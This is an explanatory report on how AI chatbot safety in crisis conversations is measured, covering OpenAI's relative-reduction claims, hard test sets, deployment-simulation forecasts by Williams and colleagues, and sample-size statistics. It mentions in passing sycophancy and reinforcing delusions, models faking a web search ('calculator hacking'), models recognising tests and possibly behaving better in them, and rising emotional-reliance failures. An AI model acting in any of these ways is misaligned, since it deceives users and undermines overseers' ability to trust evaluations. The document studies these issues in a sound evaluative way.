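The 65–80% drop in the headline refers to production traffic. Of the three figures, it is the most relevant to users but the hardest for outsiders to assess, because OpenAI gives neither the failure rates before and after nor a margin of error. For mental health, the estimate covers only "challenging conversations", so even this figure isn't an average over all conversations on the topic. For self-harm, OpenAI credits the drop to both the improved model and additional safeguards. It had also started sending some sensitive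 conversations from other models to safer ones, which could change the mix of conversations each model handles.

The automated tests and the production estimates both measure change from the same old model, so they can be compared, with those cautions in mind. For mental health, failures fell by 89% on the test and 65% in production. If failures fell by 89% in conversations like those in the test and didn't change in any others, the weighting formula implies that the test-like conversations accounted for 73% of the old model's failures. If they accounted for only half, failures in the other conversations must have fallen by about 41%. The published numbers are consistent with both cases and with many other combinations. The selection effect might also have inflated the 89%.

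For self-harm, the production estimate is slightly higher than the test result, at 65% compared with 61%. The extra safeguards or rounding in the pass rates could explain the difference. Either way, the improvement in this case doesn't seem to have been smaller in real use than on the hard test set.

The automated grader's 89% and the clinicians' 39% aren't directly comparable because the grader compared October GPT-5 with August GPT-5, while the clinicians compared October GPT-5 with GPT-4o. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the grader was far too lenient.

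The clinicians very likely judged different conversations from those in the mental health test, applied a different standard, or both. If the conversations and standard had been the same, GPT-4o's failure rate on the test would be about 13%, because October GPT-5 failed 8% of the time and that rate would be 39% lower than GPT-4o's. August GPT-5, which failed 73% of the time, would then have failed more than five times as often as GPT-4o. That is hard to believe, because Transluce found that GPT-4o reinforced delusions or mania in at least 69% of its simulated conversations.

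Readers also can't use the table to rank the topics by how well the model handles them now. Emotional reliance has the largest reductions on the test and in production, but the conversations and the definition of failure differ by topic.

The 27% and 92% scores come from a hard test set, so they don't measure how often GPT-5 mishandles real conversations. *ChatGPT*, a report on the update by the German technology site heise, wrongly applied them to real conversations in which users show signs of psychosis or mania. That would mean GPT-5 had been mishandling nearly three quarters of those conversations.

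### Relative and absolute reductions

A fall from 23% to 9% is a relative reduction of 61% and an absolute reduction of 14 percentage points. In the 100,000-conversation example, overall failures fall from 950 to 670, which is a relative reduction of 29% and an absolute reduction of 0.28 percentage points, or 280 failures. The relative reduction measures how much better the new model is than the old one, and the absolute reduction measures how many failures it prevents, but neither gives the number of failures that remain.

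For rare events, a relative figure can make a small change sound large. *Words or numbers?*, a review of how to communicate medical risks, describes the British contraceptive pill scare of 1995. Press reports and letters to doctors warned that newer pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking them, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about one extra case per 7,000 women.

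Doctors also respond to the framing. According to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, they are more inclined to prescribe a drug described as cutting the risk of death by 50% than one described as cutting it from 2% to 1%, even though both descriptions can apply to the same drug.

With chatbots, the bigger danger may be that a large relative reduction makes the problem sound nearly solved. At the time of OpenAI's post, about 1.2 million people a week were having conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's 65% reduction is compatible with very different numbers of them still getting a bad reply. If one in 20 had been getting one before, the number would fall from 60,000 people a week to 21,000. If it had been one in 2,000, the same reduction would leave 210.

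User growth also makes a difference. If the share of users in crisis stayed the same while ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users to a billion, a 65% cut in the failure rate would reduce the number of failures by only about 56%.

Developers still publish relative figures without the underlying rates. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health replies flagged by automated monitors for a possible factual error fell 71% in two months. OpenAI says that people send billions of health messages a week, but not how many replies the monitors flag. If the monitors had flagged 1% of two billion weekly replies before the drop, they would still flag 5.8 million a week after it.

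Anthropic has done something similar with sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In a chart that shows only relative performance, its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. But when Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time. That test is harder, and some of the conversations may have needed no correction, since Anthropic hadn't filtered them for bad replies. Still, a reader who saw only the first result would probably overestimate how well the models do.

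### The case for relative figures

The relative reduction in failures is a better guide than the absolute reduction to how the models differ. The failure rate on a hard test set depends mostly on how hard the developer made the set, so the absolute reduction does too. Between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, the absolute reduction was 1.5 percentage points on single messages, 22 on longer conversations and 37 on the continued ones, while the relative reduction was 50–58% on all three.

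Medical researchers have found something similar. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for a type of clinical trial, notes that relative effects tend to be more stable across groups with different starting risks, so they are easier to apply to new populations. It still recommends publishing both kinds of figure, because relative effects alone can lead readers to overestimate a benefit when the outcome is rare. (Medicine hasn't managed this very well itself. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8–20% of trials reported both.)

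A relative reduction can also be right when nobody knows the true failure rate. If a grader misses half of each model's failures, a true fall from 400 to 140 will look like a fall from 200 to 70. The absolute figures are wrong by half, but the relative reduction is 65% in both cases. False alarms make the relative reduction inaccurate. If the grader also wrongly flags 100 good replies from each model, the apparent fall is from 300 to 170, or only 43%.

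Researchers often choose trial patients who are at high risk, so a trial's absolute results may be misleading for everyone else. *Assessing and presenting summaries of evidence in Cochrane Reviews* therefore recommends taking the starting risk from good observational studies and applying the trial's relative effect to it. Similarly, a developer could measure the old model's failure rate in production traffic and apply the relative reduction in failures on the hard test set to that rate. The starting point would be realistic, but the result would still assume that failures fell by the same proportion in ordinary conversations as in hard ones.

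### Criticism of the announcement

Much of the published criticism of OpenAI's post was about missing numbers. *DT Next's Moral hazard* reprints a New York Times article by Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021. Adler called the prevalence statistics a small step but objected that OpenAI had left out historical comparisons, so nobody could tell whether things had improved. He wanted regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. Deepfake Watch likewise called statistics without such context "little more than corporate theater".

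This criticism is fair for the prevalence figures, because OpenAI gave no earlier values for them. It is less fair for the figures on bad replies, which compare October with August. Those figures don't include the level that the 65–80% reduction started from.

In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu presents the 65–80% claim alongside another of Adler's arguments, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. If OpenAI had published only the measurements that improved, readers would get a flattering picture even if every number was correct. There is no evidence that it did so, and the post includes unflattering results, such as the 73% failure rate for August GPT-5 on the mental health test.

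The clinicians' 39–52% reductions don't show how high the remaining failure rate is. A 39% reduction could leave a failure rate of 40% or of 0.4%, and OpenAI didn't publish the rate that the clinicians found. Platformer took the reductions as a sign that OpenAI "still has a ways to go", which may be true but doesn't follow from the percentages.

The claim of improvement also has some outside support. According to a New York Times article on the MIT Media Lab's website, a lab at MIT found the new model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. The lab had earlier worked with OpenAI on a study of heavy users.

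OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to Adler directly. It warned in its post that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones because its tools change, which is a reason to be careful with a quarterly series. But a developer can address this by applying the new measurement to old data, as OpenAI did when it ran its new mental health test on the August model. The closest thing to an answer came in July 2026, when Williams and colleagues published absolute failure rates for OpenAI's models in real traffic.

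## How well test-set scores have matched failure rates in use

To check whether better scores on a hard test set go with fewer failures in real conversations, a developer can measure both for several successive models. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for four versions of GPT-5 released between August 2025 and March 2026. Their study appears to be the only published check of this kind that covers self-harm. Their main interest was *deployment simulation*, an alternative to hard test sets in which a new model replies to recent real conversations before its release. They compared the forecasts from both methods with what later happened in ChatGPT.

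### Replaying real conversations

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, Williams and colleagues started from users' conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They picked user messages uniformly at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply, and a grader labeled it. They used the share of replies that failed as the forecast failure rate for production traffic.

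Because the sampling is random, easy and hard conversations appear about as often as they do in real use, so the sample provides the weighting that is unknown with a hard test set.

The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each of 20 kinds of bad behavior. Nine of these are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. The other eleven concern harmful content, and three of those matter most for crisis conversations:

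- *Self-harm* means unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide.
- *Mental health* means mirroring, reinforcing or escalating delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs.
- *Emotional reliance* means encouraging harmful dependence on the model.

After GPT-5.4 came out, Williams and colleagues ran the same graders on its real conversations and compared the results with the forecasts. They also made forecasts after the fact for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

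The study used about 1.3 million conversations. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 were with each of the three earlier models. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history. Excluding Temporary Chats could matter because someone thinking about suicide may well prefer that mode.

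The study also covers only the Thinking versions of each model, which reason before they reply, but OpenAI has said most people use its models at the lowest reasoning setting. The study gives a single failure rate for the whole period from August to early November 2025, so it can't confirm or refute OpenAI's claim that bad replies about self-harm fell by 65% during those months.

### Turning a test score into a forecast

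A simulation produces a rate directly, but a hard-set score needs converting. Williams and colleagues did the conversion by looking at how the two numbers had moved together in the past. For each category, they took the three older models and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of their hard-set and production failure rates:

log(production rate) = a × log(hard-set failure rate) + b

They then put GPT-5.4's hard-set failure rate into the equation to forecast its failure rate in production. The slope *a* determines how strongly the test score affects the forecast. If *a* is 1, halving failures on the test set halves the forecast, and if *a* is 0, the score has no effect and the forecast is an average of past production rates.

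Three data points are very few for fitting a line, and the method's forecasts were far off in some categories. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard test set for non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with crimes such as fraud. The resulting forecast was 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 11.4.

Hard-set scores were available for only nine of the 20 categories. These included self-harm but not mental health or emotional reliance, so the study's comparison between hard test sets and simulation covers only one of the three crisis topics.

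### Predicting whether failures rise or fall

The simplest check of a test is whether it correctly predicts that a type of failure will become more or less common. Nine categories and three changes of model gave 27 cases to check. In 13 of them, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard test sets did so in 7.

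That is the study's best-known result, and it appears to show that the hard test sets did little better than chance. But three of their six misses came from extremism, where no model failed any test conversation. The scores were therefore tied at zero, and Williams and colleagues counted ties as wrong predictions. This is a fair way to measure how useful the test was, since a test that no model fails gives no warning of failures in use. But it shows little about how well a hard test set works when models do fail it. Without extremism, the hard test sets were right in 7 of 10 cases and the simulation in 9 of 10.

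The simulation's advantage comes entirely from five cases where the two methods disagreed, three on extremism and two on help with violent crime. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would do better in all five about 6% of the time. The evidence favors simulation but doesn't settle which method is better.

In the other 14 cases, where the production rate changed less, the hard test sets predicted the direction of the change correctly 9 times and the simulation 8 times. Neither is much better than guessing. Many of these changes are so small that the measured direction may be due to sampling error.

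All three self-harm results are among these 14. The production rate for self-harm never changed by a factor of 1.5, so the 12-to-7 result contains no information about self-harm.

### The self-harm results

Few figures for self-harm have been published. The simulation forecasts each model's results by replaying conversations from the previous model.

| Model | Failures on hard test set | Forecast from simulation (per 100,000 turns) | Rate in production (per 100,000 turns) |
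|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | none | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The failure rate on the hard test set varies by a factor of more than five, while the production rate stays between 3.7 and 5.6. GPT-5.1 did noticeably worse than GPT-5 on the test, but its production rate was almost the same.

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate on the hard test set fell by 72%, from 4.7% to 1.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the improvement on self-harm as statistically significant. In production, the failure rate fell by only 26%, from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 turns.

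The production figures aren't precise enough to show that about a third of the improvement carried over into real use. Williams and colleagues don't report the number of cases behind each rate. If they graded one reply per conversation, 5.0 per 100,000 in a sample of about 200,000 is about 10 failures, and 3.7 per 100,000 in about 700,000 is about 26. If the two models had the same true failure rate, samples of this size would show a fall at least this large about a quarter of the time. A reasonable margin of error for the change is from a fall of about 64% to a rise of about 50%.

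The drop could easily be due to chance, and a larger GPT-5.2 sample wouldn't have helped much. With 700,000 conversations for each model, the same rates would mean 35 failures against 26, and a gap like that would appear by chance about 15% of the time.

The same numbers are evidence against a 72% fall in production. After a fall that large, we would expect about 10 failures in the GPT-5.4 sample, but there were 26. Even allowing for the uncertainty in GPT-5.2's rate, the chance of finding that many after a 72% fall is only about 1 in 200. We don't know whether GPT-5.4 gave fewer harmful replies about self-harm than GPT-5.2 did, but if it did, the improvement was very probably smaller than the one on the hard test set.

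(The 72% isn't exact either. When OpenAI reran GPT-5.2 on the hard test set for a later system card, it failed 3.9% of the time, which would make the fall 67%.)

### Why the hard-set forecast came out closer

For GPT-5.4, the forecast based on the hard test set was 4.5 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns, and the forecast from the simulation was 5.5. The actual rate was 3.7, so the forecast based on the hard test set was closer.

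This forecast won because the test score had little effect on it. Redoing the fit with the rounded figures in the table gives a slope of about 0.14, which means that halving the failures on the hard test set lowers the forecast by only about 9%. Failures on the test fell by 72%, and the fit predicted a fall of about 17% in production. The forecast was good because it used the record of production rates, which had been close to 5 for three models in a row, and it could not have been made from the hard-set scores alone.

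The slope is little better than a guess, because the three production rates it comes from are so similar, and based on so few failures, that the differences between them could all be noise.

The simulation didn't do especially well on self-harm. For GPT-5.2, it forecast 1.3 failures per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 5.0, nearly four times as high. The forecast was based on two or three failures in a sample of around 200,000 replies, so one or two more or fewer would have changed it a lot. The simulation and the hard test set each correctly predicted whether the failure rate would rise or fall for two of the three changes of model, and they were wrong about the same one.

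### Mental health and emotional reliance

The results for the other two crisis topics cast more doubt on both kinds of test. Williams and colleagues had no hard-set scores to compare for these topics, but OpenAI had published results from its simulated conversations with artificial users, which can be compared with the production rates.

| Topic | Failures in simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Forecast published before release | Revised forecast | Production, GPT-5.2 | Production, GPT-5.4 |
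|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 4.5% to 2.3% | 2.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 2.5% to 1.5% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 4.7% to 1.5% | 9.6 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |

(The last four columns are failures per 100,000 turns.)

GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on all three topics in simulated conversations but worse on two of them in production. The rise in mental health failures in production, from 3.5 to 5.2, could be chance, since it is based on about 7 failures for GPT-5.2 and 36 for GPT-5.4. Emotional reliance failures became two and a half times as common in production, with roughly 25 in the GPT-5.2 sample and about 225 in the larger GPT-5.4 sample, so that rise could not be chance. In simulated conversations, they fell by 68%.

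Replaying real conversations did not predict the rise in emotional reliance. The forecast rate was 10.6, slightly below the old rate, but the actual rate was three times the forecast. OpenAI had written in its system card that, given the forecasts, "very significant increases" in bad behavior were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories.

The study doesn't explain what happened. One possible cause is that the new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation. The earlier replies come from the old model, and the user was responding to that model. If GPT-5.4 encourages attachment gradually, or people talk to it differently, replaying GPT-5.2's conversations would miss much of the effect. However, Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. Emotional reliance may be an exception, but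 they don't report those results by category.

Models may also behave better in some tests because they recognize them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or from real use, it labeled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with 99–100% of transcripts from several traditional tests. Those traditional tests covered coding, mathematics and deception, not crises. Recognition is unlikely to explain the results on OpenAI's hard test sets, which come from real conversations, but it could affect scores in conversations with artificial users.

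### Comparison with assuming no change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. It requires only the old model's last measured failure rate, with no simulation or test set.

The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were slightly worse on average than assuming no change, though they were better in 11 of the 20 categories. Assuming no change was more accurate on all three crisis topics. For self-harm, it predicted a rate of 5.0 and the simulation predicted 5.5, while the actual rate was 3.7. For mental health, the predictions were 3.5 and 3.1, and the actual rate was 5.2. For emotional reliance, they were 12.6 and 10.6, and the actual rate was 32.1.

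Williams and colleagues give two reasons. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favors a forecast of no change, and their simulation had some built-in bias that is most visible when rates change little. They also note that in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8. That is encouraging, because developers most need to know about large changes. But this comparison favors the simulation, because choosing only categories that changed this much guarantees that a no-change forecast will be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each. Nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

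The same caution applies to the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all three forecast models. Some kinds of failure are far more common than others, so any method that predicts more failures for sexual content than for self-harm will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change.

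### Registered forecasts and later corrections

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. Registering them in advance makes it harder to adjust the analysis later to get a better-looking result. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. They say nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day.

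They then found two mistakes. One was in the code that converted hard-set scores into forecasts, and fixing it made the hard test sets look better. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Fixing that made the simulation look worse compared with assuming no change.

| Stage | Simulation better than assuming no change | p-value | Simulation better than hard test sets | p-value |
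|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing results | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

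The final comparison with the hard test sets is just under that line. Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Only the March 6 forecasts came entirely before the release, and they didn't beat the hard test sets by a significant margin, even though the hard-set forecasts still contained the error that made them worse. The team deserves credit for publishing all three rows, because a less careful group might have stopped at 0.006 instead of making two corrections that went against their own method.

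Crisis conversations also have very little effect on the results of these tests. A forecast scores higher when it makes the observed number of failures more probable, and common failures dominate the average score. In the comparison with assuming no change, made-up facts count for about 700 times as much as self-harm. Nearly all of the simulation's lead over the hard test sets comes from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism.

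### Where the forecasts go wrong

A replay can misestimate failure rates in use because the test setup differs from the real product or because people start having different conversations. Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of the setup by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the conversations were the same, any remaining gap between the replayed and real failure rates comes from the setup.

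The test setup caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35.2. With a perfect setup, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They say they have since fixed this.

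Production failure rates also drift while a model is in use. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes edits the standing instructions that ChatGPT's models receive, and the mix of users and topics also shifts. This drift is another reason not to read much into a fall from 5.0 to 3.7. It also suggests that a simulation should use the most recent conversations available. Williams and colleagues reached that conclusion only after drawing their samples from longer periods.

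Results on hard test sets have differed from live measurements on other occasions. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on the mental health hard test set than the previous month's version of GPT-5 Instant, while early live measurements showed a slight improvement, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI noted that its test conversations are closer to a worst case, since they are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures tripled in simulated self-harm conversations, but no increase in failures was visible in live traffic.

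### Failures too rare to forecast

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the method can't measure behavior that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages.

Self-harm failures occurred about once in 27,000 turns with GPT-5.4, and mental health failures about once in 19,000. Both rates are above the floor, but they could easily fall below it if a developer counted only failures with users under 18, or only the most dangerous replies. Rare failures still add up in a product of this size. A failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages occurs 5,000 times in a billion.

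Larger samples can measure lower failure rates, but the rarer the failure, the larger the sample has to be. OpenAI says that for the rarest failures it will still need adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad replies. This seems right, and it is the best argument for keeping hard test sets, because a tester can write in an afternoon the kind of conversation that occurs once in ten million and may never appear in a random sample.

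Kinds of failure that nobody has thought to look for must be more common for the simulation to detect them. Williams and colleagues had an automated system search the conversations for new forms of misbehavior. With 700,000 conversations, they expected it to find any new type that occurred at least 2.9 times per 100,000 turns, assuming it never overlooked a type that appeared ten or more times in the sample. All self-harm failures together occurred 3.7 times per 100,000 turns, so a new way of mishandling suicidal users would have to be nearly as common as all the known ways combined for the search to find it reliably.

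### Forecasting from public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

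Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance. An outside auditor could use them to tell roughly which failures are common and which are rare.

WildChat isn't good enough for measuring self-harm failures. At GPT-5.4's production rate, 100,000 conversations would contain about four failures, and a model that failed half as often would have about two, so an auditor couldn't tell the two models apart with any confidence. WildChat is also several years old, and people may now confide in chatbots in ways they didn't in 2023. Its advantage is that anyone can use it to test models from several companies, although Williams and colleagues checked its forecasts only against ChatGPT,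 the source of its conversations.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published forecasts for two more models since GPT-5.4, but no outcomes for either.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included forecasts based on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations. OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. GPT-5.5 failed 4.1% of the self-harm hard test set, three times GPT-5.4's rate. A sharp rise in production failures would have been evidence that the hard test set predicts failures in use. But OpenAI changed its simulation so much over the following months that it could no longer compare the forecasts fairly with the production rates. It said it would prioritize such checks for future system cards.

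The next forecast, for GPT-5.6 Sol, first appeared on June 26 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), when only a small group of partners had access to the model, and again on July 9 in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol replay GPT-5.5's conversations and compared the two simulations with each other, so that any bias in the setup would affect both models. The setup had also improved, with a typical error of a factor of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations.

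OpenAI forecast that disallowed mental health replies would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns, and that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. It forecast no other significant changes, including for self-harm, even though failures on the self-harm hard test set fell from 8.3% to 5.5%.

OpenAI used a loose standard for significance. It counted a change if a difference that large had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and it did not adjust for testing many categories at once. In March it had published forecasts for 11 categories of harmful content. If it tested the same number here and nothing had changed, there would be up to a 69% chance of at least one false finding and a 30% chance of two or more. The predicted improvement in the mental health category may be real, but the production data is needed to confirm it.

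Readers also can't compare the new rates with the old ones. The mental health failure rate of 0.02–0.03%, or 20 to 30 per 100,000 turns, is several times the 5.2 that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4. Over the same few months, the harassment rate fell from 63.4 for GPT-5.4 to a forecast of 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models don't usually get several times worse in one category and several times better in another between releases, so the graders or definitions probably changed.

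GPT-6 Astra followed in September. In the self-harm section of its system card, OpenAI went back to reporting scores on hard conversations and did not forecast failure rates in ChatGPT. It did use a simulation for Astra, but on 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees. In a forum post about the study, Williams and colleagues had argued that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses." GPT-5.4 is still the only model with a published scorecard for its registered forecasts on crisis conversations.

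## How many conversations it takes to measure a rare failure

Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, but these were still too few to show whether self-harm failures had become less common since GPT-5.2. A developer usually needs less data to show that a failure rate is below a given limit than to show that a new model fails slightly less often than an old one.

### The rule of three

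If a model fails in a share *p* of turns, the chance that *n* independent turns all go well is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln(0.05), or 2.996. Rounding that to 3 gives the *rule of three*:

95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 turns without a single failure.

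That test is hard to pass, even for a good model. A model that fails once in 200,000 turns has half the allowed failure rate, but it would still produce at least one failure in 78% of such tests. To have an 80% chance of producing no failures, a model would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 1.3 million turns.

A developer who sees one failure needs about 474,000 turns in total to still show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. With two failures, the total rises to about 630,000. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software trained by trial and error, reports similar growth. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The developer should fix the sample size in advance. Grading 300,000 turns, and continuing to 474,000 only if exactly one fails, raises the chance of wrongly passing a model whose true failure rate is exactly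 1 in 100,000 from 5% to about 7.6%.

Safety tests are often much smaller than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives no harmful answers to these requests could still fail on up to 0.57% of similar requests, or about 1 in 175.

Kaur also calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. Suppose you think a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two candidates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, it would fall to about 7%. A test of this size is therefore nearly useless for measuring rare failures, although it is quite informative about common ones.

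The upper bound isn't an estimate of the failure rate. Drug regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in trials but that doctors reported later. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. If nobody in a trial of 300 people had it, the bound is 1 in 100, however rare it really is. Suppose a developer tests one safeguard on 300,000 turns and another on 3,000, and finds no failures in either. Concluding that the second fails 100 times as often would be the same mistake.

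*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that cautious upper bounds can cause problems in later calculations and decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead. For self-harm failures, that would include the rates measured for earlier models.

### When turns aren't independent

The rule of three assumes that every turn is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose 300,000 turns come from 30,000 users with ten turns each. A model that mishandles one of a user's messages may well mishandle the next, because the person, the topic and the earlier conversation are the same. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of turns by

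1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of turns per user and *ρ* is the correlation between two turns from the same user. For rare failures, *ρ* is roughly the chance that a second turn fails if the first did. If that chance is 10%, the 300,000 turns are worth about 158,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 53,000. If all of a user's turns succeed or fail together, the sample is worth only 30,000 turns and the bound is 1 in 10,000.

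Grading one turn per user avoids the correlation between turns from the same person, but it counts someone who sends two messages as much as someone who sends two thousand. To estimate a failure rate per turn, the developer has to weight each user's grade by the number of messages they sent.

Near-duplicate prompts cause a similar problem in test sets. Running 1,000 prompts 300 times each produces 300,000 replies, but none of them show how the model handles messages unlike those 1,000. If the model handles all 1,000 prompts well, the upper bound on the share of prompts it handles badly is 3 in 1,000, however many times the developer runs each one.

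Repeating a prompt helps to establish how a model handles that particular prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with the majority verdict from 20 replies to the same prompt. The verdict from a single reply differed from the 20-reply majority for about 7.5% of prompts, and the majority verdict from three replies differed for about 5%.

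Changing traffic is harder to correct for. If the share of messages from people in crisis doubled, self-harm failures per 100,000 turns would roughly double too, without any change in the model. A clean sample from March can't rule that out for June. (A grader that misses half of all failures would also double the bound.)

### Comparing two models

The rule of three is most useful when the developer expects to see no failures at all. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for a sample of 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the rate would very probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases anyway, so they added a comparison group. Developers can also expect some self-harm failures, because even GPT-5.4 produced 3.7 per 100,000 turns.

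To compare failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent turns needed from each model is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

According to the formula, detecting a fall from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000 takes about 4 million turns per model, while detecting the fall from 23% to 9% on OpenAI's hard test set takes about 100 conversations per model. This difference is the main reason developers use hard test sets.

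Part of that gap comes from the difference in size between the two improvements, since the first is a 26% fall and the second is a 61% fall. The next table separates the two effects.

| Relative reduction | Failures expected from the old model in production | Turns per model, old rate 5 per 100,000 | Conversations per model, old rate 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 30 million | 5,100 |
| 26% | 200 | 4 million | 700 |
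| 50% | 47 | 940,000 | 165 |
| 65% | 25 | 500,000 | 90 |

Detecting the same 26% reduction takes nearly 6,000 times fewer conversations with the hard test set than in production. The second column shows why. Detecting a given relative reduction requires a certain number of failures, and when failures are rare, as they are in production, the developer has to grade a huge number of good replies to find them.

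Both samples have to be large. Even with unlimited data on the new model, 200,000 turns from the old model would be too few, because the standard error of the old model's failure rate would be about 1.6 per 100,000 and the developer is trying to detect a difference of 1.3 per 100,000.

Four million turns isn't a lot of traffic for OpenAI. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and 4 million is less than 0.2% of that. Grading them all is the expensive part, and before a release the new model also has to write 4 million replies.

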